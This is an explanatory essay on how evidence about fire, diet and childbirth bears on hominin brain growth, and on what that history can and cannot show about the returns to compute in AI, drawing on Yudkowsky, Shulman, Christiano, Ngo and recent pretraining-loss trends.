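The best early evidence of people *making* fire comes from a site more than 400,000 years old at Barnham in Suffolk, England, which a team led by the British Museum reported in December 2025. The team found a patch of heated clay, hand axes shattered by heat and two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. According to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025), the team spent four years studying the clay to rule out a natural cause. Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000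 years ago* reports that the fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals and that they lit fires there on several occasions. The oldest evidence known before this, from northern France, was about 50,000 years old.

People can cook without knowing how to make fire if they keep a natural one burning. African sites suggest that hominins used natural fire over a million years ago. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* dates the first use by *Homo erectus* to about 1.5 million years ago, in South Africa and Kenya.

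| Years ago | Brain size | Evidence of fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–1.5 million | First burst of growth, to about 825 ml in *Homo ergaster* | Possible use at the very end of the period |
| 1.5 million–700,000 | Little change | Use of natural fire in Africa |
| 700,000–10,000 | Second burst, to about 1,500 ml | Fire-making at Barnham, about 400,000 years ago |

The first burst of brain growth began about half a million years before even the earliest of these dates. Older hearths may have existed and vanished, but the cooking hypothesis currently depends on assuming that they did. Meat, marrow and pounded tubers explain the early growth without that assumption.

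Cooking fits the second burst better. A group that depends on natural fire goes back to raw food whenever the fire dies, and a brain needs energy every day. People who could light a fire at will could rely on cooked food, and perhaps feed a brain that raw food would not always support. But the second burst was under way some 300,000 years before the fire-making at Barnham, so fire-making may have sustained the growth without starting it. Barnham is also a single site in England, so it is weak evidence of how common the skill was, especially in Africa, where *Homo sapiens* evolved.

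### The obstetrical dilemma

Even with enough food, childbirth could limit brain size. In 1960 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the conflict between walking and birth the "obstetrical dilemma". Upright walking reshaped the hominin pelvis into a short, rounded bowl and, on Washburn's account, kept the birth canal narrow. Brains then grew until babies' heads barely fitted. Hominins evolved to give birth earlier, while babies' heads were still small enough to fit, which is why human newborns are so helpless.

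Human babies are born with much of their brain growth still to come. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is 28% as large as its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. If humans matched that average, a newborn's brain would be about 570 ml instead of 400 ml. A head of the same shape would then be roughly an eighth larger in every dimension, and newborns' heads already fit tightly through the birth canal.

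But human pregnancy is longer than expected for a primate of our size (Nelson, 2016, *The Obstetrical Dilemma*). It lasts about 38 weeks, compared with 32–34 in chimpanzees and 37 in gorillas. A human newborn's brain is also about 2.7 times as large as a newborn chimpanzee's, and it is unfinished only in comparison with the very large adult human brain.

Holly Dunsworth and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2012. A fetus needs more energy each week, but a mother's body can sustain only a certain rate of energy use for months. They hypothesized that birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than she can supply. Brain growth would add to the strain late in pregnancy. Nelson reports that a chimpanzee fetus's brain growth slows after about 22 weeks, while a human's speeds up.

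Breastfeeding typically takes more energy than late pregnancy, which is a difficulty for the idea that babies are born when their mothers reach a metabolic limit. A mother who can meet the demands of breastfeeding doesn't seem to have been at her limit a few weeks earlier, unless there is a separate limit on what she can pass through the placenta. *Take it to the limit* leaves open whether the pelvis or metabolism determines when birth happens.

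The metabolic and birth-canal explanations may be compatible. *Humans as inverted bats* distinguishes explanations of how birth is timed from explanations of why the baby's head evolved to fit so tightly in the birth canal. A mother's metabolism could trigger labour, while natural selection through deaths in childbirth adjusted the timing of labour and the width of the birth canal.

### What a wider pelvis costs

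Washburn's argument depends on a wider pelvis being worse for walking. The usual reason comes from a model of a person standing on one leg. The body's weight tends to tip the pelvis down on the unsupported side, and muscles at the side of the hip hold it level. In a wider pelvis, the weight acts further from the hip joint, so the muscles should have to pull harder and use more energy.

Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, measured people walking and running and found that those with wider hips used no more energy. The static model, which predicts that wider hips require more energy, leaves out how people move, and small changes in gait may cancel the disadvantage.

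Childbirth could also limit brain size. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* summarises a 2025 genetic study of pelvic shape that used the UK Biobank, a large store of scans, DNA and health records from British volunteers. People with wider birth canals tended to walk more slowly and had a greater risk of hip arthritis. Narrower canals were associated with fewer disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the abdominal organs, but with more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans.

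This partly supports the obstetrical dilemma. Walking slowly doesn't necessarily waste energy, so the study and the treadmill results can both be right. The pelvic floor also provides a reason for a narrow birth canal that is unrelated to walking. It is less clear how much these drawbacks mattered to hominins. Hip arthritis mostly develops after people have had their children, when selection against it is weak, whereas obstructed labour can kill both mother and baby.

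The study also found that genes account for 25–40% of the variation in the size of the birth canal. Selection could therefore widen the canal if the benefits outweighed the harm.

### A cost that brains can grow around

The birth canal is better understood as one of several pressures against larger brains than as a fixed limit on adult brain size. About 70% of an adult's brain volume grows after birth, so a species could evolve a larger adult brain by growing more of it after birth, with no change in its size at birth.

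Brain growth after birth makes delivery easier but requires more energy and care during childhood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* found that the brain's share of the body's resting energy use peaks in childhood, at about two-thirds, rather than at birth. Children grow slowly during these years and depend on adults for food, so a larger brain would probably mean longer dependence and more food from parents and relatives.

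Past human brains also suggest that childbirth does not limit brains to their present size. People of the late Ice Age had larger brains than people do now, and their mothers could still give birth to them. They may have had larger bodies and roomier pelves, but that would mean the limit set by the pelvis can change with body size.

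## What brain growth can and cannot show about returns to compute

Neither food nor childbirth set a fixed limit on hominin brain size, so forecasters who use this history to predict AI have to say which changes in the benefits or drawbacks of larger brains led to the growth.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known attempt is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether an AI could keep improving itself by acquiring more hardware and better algorithms, and looked to hominins for evidence.

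A body can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else, and selection shifts energy between these uses until the last unit adds the same fitness in each. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms (the way its circuits process information), so that it can do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and shift the saved energy to other uses. Because hominin brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that extra tissue must have added a good deal of ability, and extra ability a good deal of fitness. The economic parallel is the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting leads people to spend more on lighting because each unit of spending buys more light.

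Yudkowsky thinks the difference between humans and chimpanzees is mostly algorithmic rather than a result of brain size. He reasons that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up australopith brain were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. This inference is shaky because it assumes that selection for size was strong all along. If food was short, brains could have stayed small for millions of years even without an algorithmic obstacle.

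Hominin brain growth supports only modest conclusions about AI. Hominins became human without a hundredfold increase in brain size, over millions of years in which their brains' algorithms also improved. This counts against the view that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. But Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the returns to brain size, and he calls it pointless to predict advanced AI from hardware trends alone, because better algorithms keep changing what the same hardware can do.

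He also doubts that the end of brain growth puts an upper limit on those returns. Difficult births could explain why nobody has a triple-sized head, even if such a head would hold a superintelligence. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Yudkowsky infers that recent selection for larger brains has not been strong. That could be because extra brain tissue stopped adding much ability, or because greater ability stopped leading to more children (John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's standard example of extreme intelligence, had one).

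### A model of the inference

The argument assumes that better algorithms drove the growth. To see how much depends on this, let the reproductive benefit of a brain of size B be

V(B) = a(kB)^α / α,

and let its cost be cB. Here k is the efficiency of the brain's algorithms, a is how much ability is worth in offspring, and c is the fitness cost of each gram. The exponent α (below 1, and not 0) sets how fast the benefit tails off. When α is close to 1, each gram helps almost as much as the one before. When α is negative, the benefit levels off towards a ceiling. Brain size settles where marginal return equals marginal cost:

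a·k^α·B^(α−1) = c, which gives B = (a·k^α / c)^(1/(1−α)).

A better algorithm lets each gram of brain do more work, but it also makes further thinking less valuable because the animal already thinks better. The brain grows only if α is above 0. As α approaches 0, the benefit approaches the logarithmic curve used earlier to show where selection stops, for which the two effects cancel exactly.

For every value of α, brains get larger if brain tissue needs less energy or if a new way of life makes ability worth more. The table gives the change in either one that would triple brain size on its own.

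| How the benefit tails off | Better algorithms (k) | Cheaper tissue (c) | More valuable ability (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (α = 0.5) | k triples | c falls by 42% | a rises by 73% |
| Logarithmically (α near 0) | No improvement is enough | c falls by 67% | a triples |
| Towards a ceiling (α = −1) | Improvement shrinks the brain | c falls by 89% | a rises ninefold |

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds if algorithms improved while a and c stayed the same. But meat, cooking and shared child care probably lowered c. Once mothers are well fed, the fitness cost of brain tissue can fall much further than the calories it requires, so a ninefold fall in c is less extreme than it sounds. Changes in a and c also multiply. If a tripled and c fell to a third, brains would triple in size even with α at −1. Sexual selection could raise a as well. If hominins preferred clever mates, larger brains would improve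 fitness without doing any more thinking per gram.

So we can't infer the returns from brain growth alone. We could infer more if we could measure how far the cost, c, fell. If c had halved and nothing else had changed, a tripling in brain size would imply an α of about 0.37.

Even a precise α would combine two relationships, and AI forecasters need only one of them. Suppose ability grows as B^p and its value in offspring grows as ability^q. Then α is p × q, and returns to compute resemble p. Doubling the brain might double ability (p = 1) in a world where ability brings diminishing rewards (q = 0.5), or it might raise ability by only 41% (p = 0.5) in a world where rewards grow in proportion to ability (q = 1). Selection produces the same brain size in both cases, so fossils can provide evidence about the product but not about p alone.

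### Shulman's scaled-up primate

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts more weight on brain size. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, relying on Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts. Humans also have a longer childhood than chimpanzees. Shulman compared the larger brain to a larger AI model and the longer childhood to more training. He pointed out that larger models and more training have repeatedly given AI systems new abilities, including some that sceptics had said were out of reach.

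Shulman argues that other animals don't spend so long learning in childhood because they die too early. An animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving a 30-month childhood, so a long education is nearly worthless to it. Humans are large and long-lived, and language gives a child far more to learn. What people learn also helps them feed a larger brain, so Shulman calls this a self-reinforcing niche, which is much like the feedback loop in the cultural brain hypothesis.

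In the model, that niche raises a and lowers c, so it would enlarge brains whether α was high or low. The growth therefore doesn't measure returns on either Shulman's account or Yudkowsky's. The case for scaling has to rest on the neuron counts and on evidence from AI itself.

Shulman's account does give a good reason why AI need not stop growing where brains did. Patel suggested that a neural network doesn't risk being eaten during a long education, and Shulman agreed, adding that developers don't have to divide their resources between thinking, immunity and muscle. AI systems also don't face famine, and no birth canal limits their size. Twice as much training costs a developer roughly twice as much, whereas each extra month of childhood multiplies an animal's risk of dying before it can use what it learned. Shulman says a brain as large as ours would warrant millions of years of education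 under the rule developers use to balance model size against training data.

### What would doubling the brain do?

Patel asked why, if intelligence is so useful, evolution hasn't made everyone as clever as the cleverest people. Shulman replied that the benefits and drawbacks look closely balanced. Doubling the brain's size would raise its share of the body's energy use from 20% to about 40%, which could be fatal in a famine, and the gain in ability would be modest.

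Shulman estimates that gain from brain scans of living people. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, and its correlation with cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3. Shulman treats a doubling as eight standard deviations of brain size and multiplies by 0.25, which gives two standard deviations of ability. That would take an average person to roughly the 98th percentile.

The arithmetic is about right. Doubling brain size is an increase of ten standard deviations if each adds the same number of grams, or about seven if each multiplies brain size by the same factor. The gain is then between 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations.

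The extrapolation is much less reliable than the arithmetic. Nobody alive has a brain seven standard deviations above average, so the estimate extends a line far beyond the data. The correlation also may not be causal. Yudkowsky notes that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could increase both brain size and test scores. Living people with different brain sizes still have nearly the same brain design and length of childhood, whereas a species that evolved a brain twice the size would have had time to reorganise it and to lengthen the childhood in which it learns.

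By the same method, tripling a brain from chimpanzee size would add only about three to five standard deviations. Yet a person three standard deviations below the human average can usually speak in sentences, which no chimpanzee can do. Either most of the difference between the species came from something other than size, or the slope among living people is a poor guide to large changes. The estimate is consistent with both, so it gives little reason to expect either large or small gains from scaling AI.

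### Changing selection and one-time gains

Some forecasters focus more on the speed of the change than on brain size. They argue that humans became vastly more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, so AI might also improve abruptly at some point. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that selection pressures had changed along the way. Evolution selected chimpanzee ancestors for survival and reproduction, and barely at all for building up technology or culture. Once those abilities began to affect fitness, they improved quickly because there had been so little selection for them before. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer easy gains unexploited, and progress should be smoother.

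Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied in 2020 that selection may not have neglected culture. Culture might be nearly useless to an animal until its other skills are good enough, or cultural skills might be too complex to evolve without those other skills. In both cases, progress could be abrupt even if selection had favoured culture from the start. Ngo gave about a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will consistently pursue the equivalent changes. One reason for doubt is that the field dismissed neural networks for years. Another is that developers train AI on tasks that are easy to measure, and may miss abilities that those tasks don't reward.

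Christiano's objection still weakens the analogy. Even clumsy, short-sighted developers can aim for intelligence, which hominin evolution did not. Ngo's reply shows that AI progress could be abrupt for other reasons, but we would need evidence from AI to support them.

People also dispute whether cultural learning was a gain that can happen only once. Individual humans may be much cleverer than chimpanzees, or they may be only somewhat cleverer but able to draw on what their ancestors worked out. Yudkowsky treats the relative contributions of individual intelligence and inherited knowledge as an open problem, which is harder to solve because there are so many more humans than chimpanzees.

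Small improvements in learning can have large effects on culture. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten generations. At 95%, it lasts about twenty. A group that kept inventing skills at the same steady rate would therefore end up with twice as many. Shulman makes a similar point about Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques because it forgot skills faster than it invented them.

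Computers already copy text perfectly, and AI models start their training with much of what humans have written. AI therefore can't gain again from crossing the copying threshold that hominins crossed. A forecast based on brain size should exclude any part of the human advance that came from better copying. Compute could still make AI more inventive, which is a separate source of growth.

### Sutskever's slope

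At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, would run short of new data. He offered hominin brains as a precedent for finding a new way to scale. One of his slides plotted brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales, with most mammals along one line and hominins along a steeper one.

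Both axes of that graph measure size, so the slope shows how much larger brains were in hominins with larger bodies but doesn't measure how much ability the extra tissue added. The slope also need not reflect a new rule of growth. If hominin bodies became 50% heavier while brains tripled because food got easier to find, the graph would show a slope of about 2.7, far steeper than the mammal line, even though body size did not cause the brain growth. The slide is fair evidence that a lineage can depart from an old trend, but no evidence that the departure improved the returns to brain tissue or that AI developers will find something similar.

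### Evidence from AI itself

AI has limits with no close counterpart in hominins. Developers need chips, electricity and training data, and they stop spending when the extra ability no longer seems worth the money. In 2023 Shulman thought existing chip factories could support a $100 billion training run, but that a trillion-dollar run would need new factories, which take years to build. However, researchers can measure the returns to compute directly, which they cannot do for the returns to hominin brain growth.

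The usual measure is pretraining loss. A model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%, provided that neither model size nor data was a bottleneck. Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. At that rate, tripling compute lowers loss by only about 5%.

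With the algorithms held fixed, AI needs exponentially more hardware to reduce loss steadily, a pattern that Yudkowsky thought hominin history was evidence against. The AI pattern and hominin history can be compatible, because hominin algorithms were improving too and because a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. As Yudkowsky remarked in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

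The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The evaluation group METR analysed the 13 models in that trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

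This shows that pretraining still yields gains. The chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) attributes the acceleration to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of research and its unused compute at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects both better algorithms and larger training runs, and the rapid improvement may not last.

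Loss also misses a large part of recent progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. Developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, as developers adopted reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a flat loss curve doesn't mean that compute stopped helping.

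Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which is what k represents in the brain model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated this reduction by training small models on each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from data has no obvious parallel in brains, except perhaps that human children now have better things to learn from.

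These figures may not hold for the largest models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Efficiency then depends on scale, so k is no longer a separate number that multiplies compute. Yudkowsky suspected something similar in hominins, with larger brains making better algorithms more valuable and vice versa.

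Among the largest models, algorithms seem to have mattered more than compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations each. These figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

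Those modest training runs don't imply low returns to compute, because a company's spending depends on chip prices and expected revenue as well as on what compute adds, just as brain size depended on food and on the value of being clever. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that use compute, so some of the returns to compute show up later as better algorithms.
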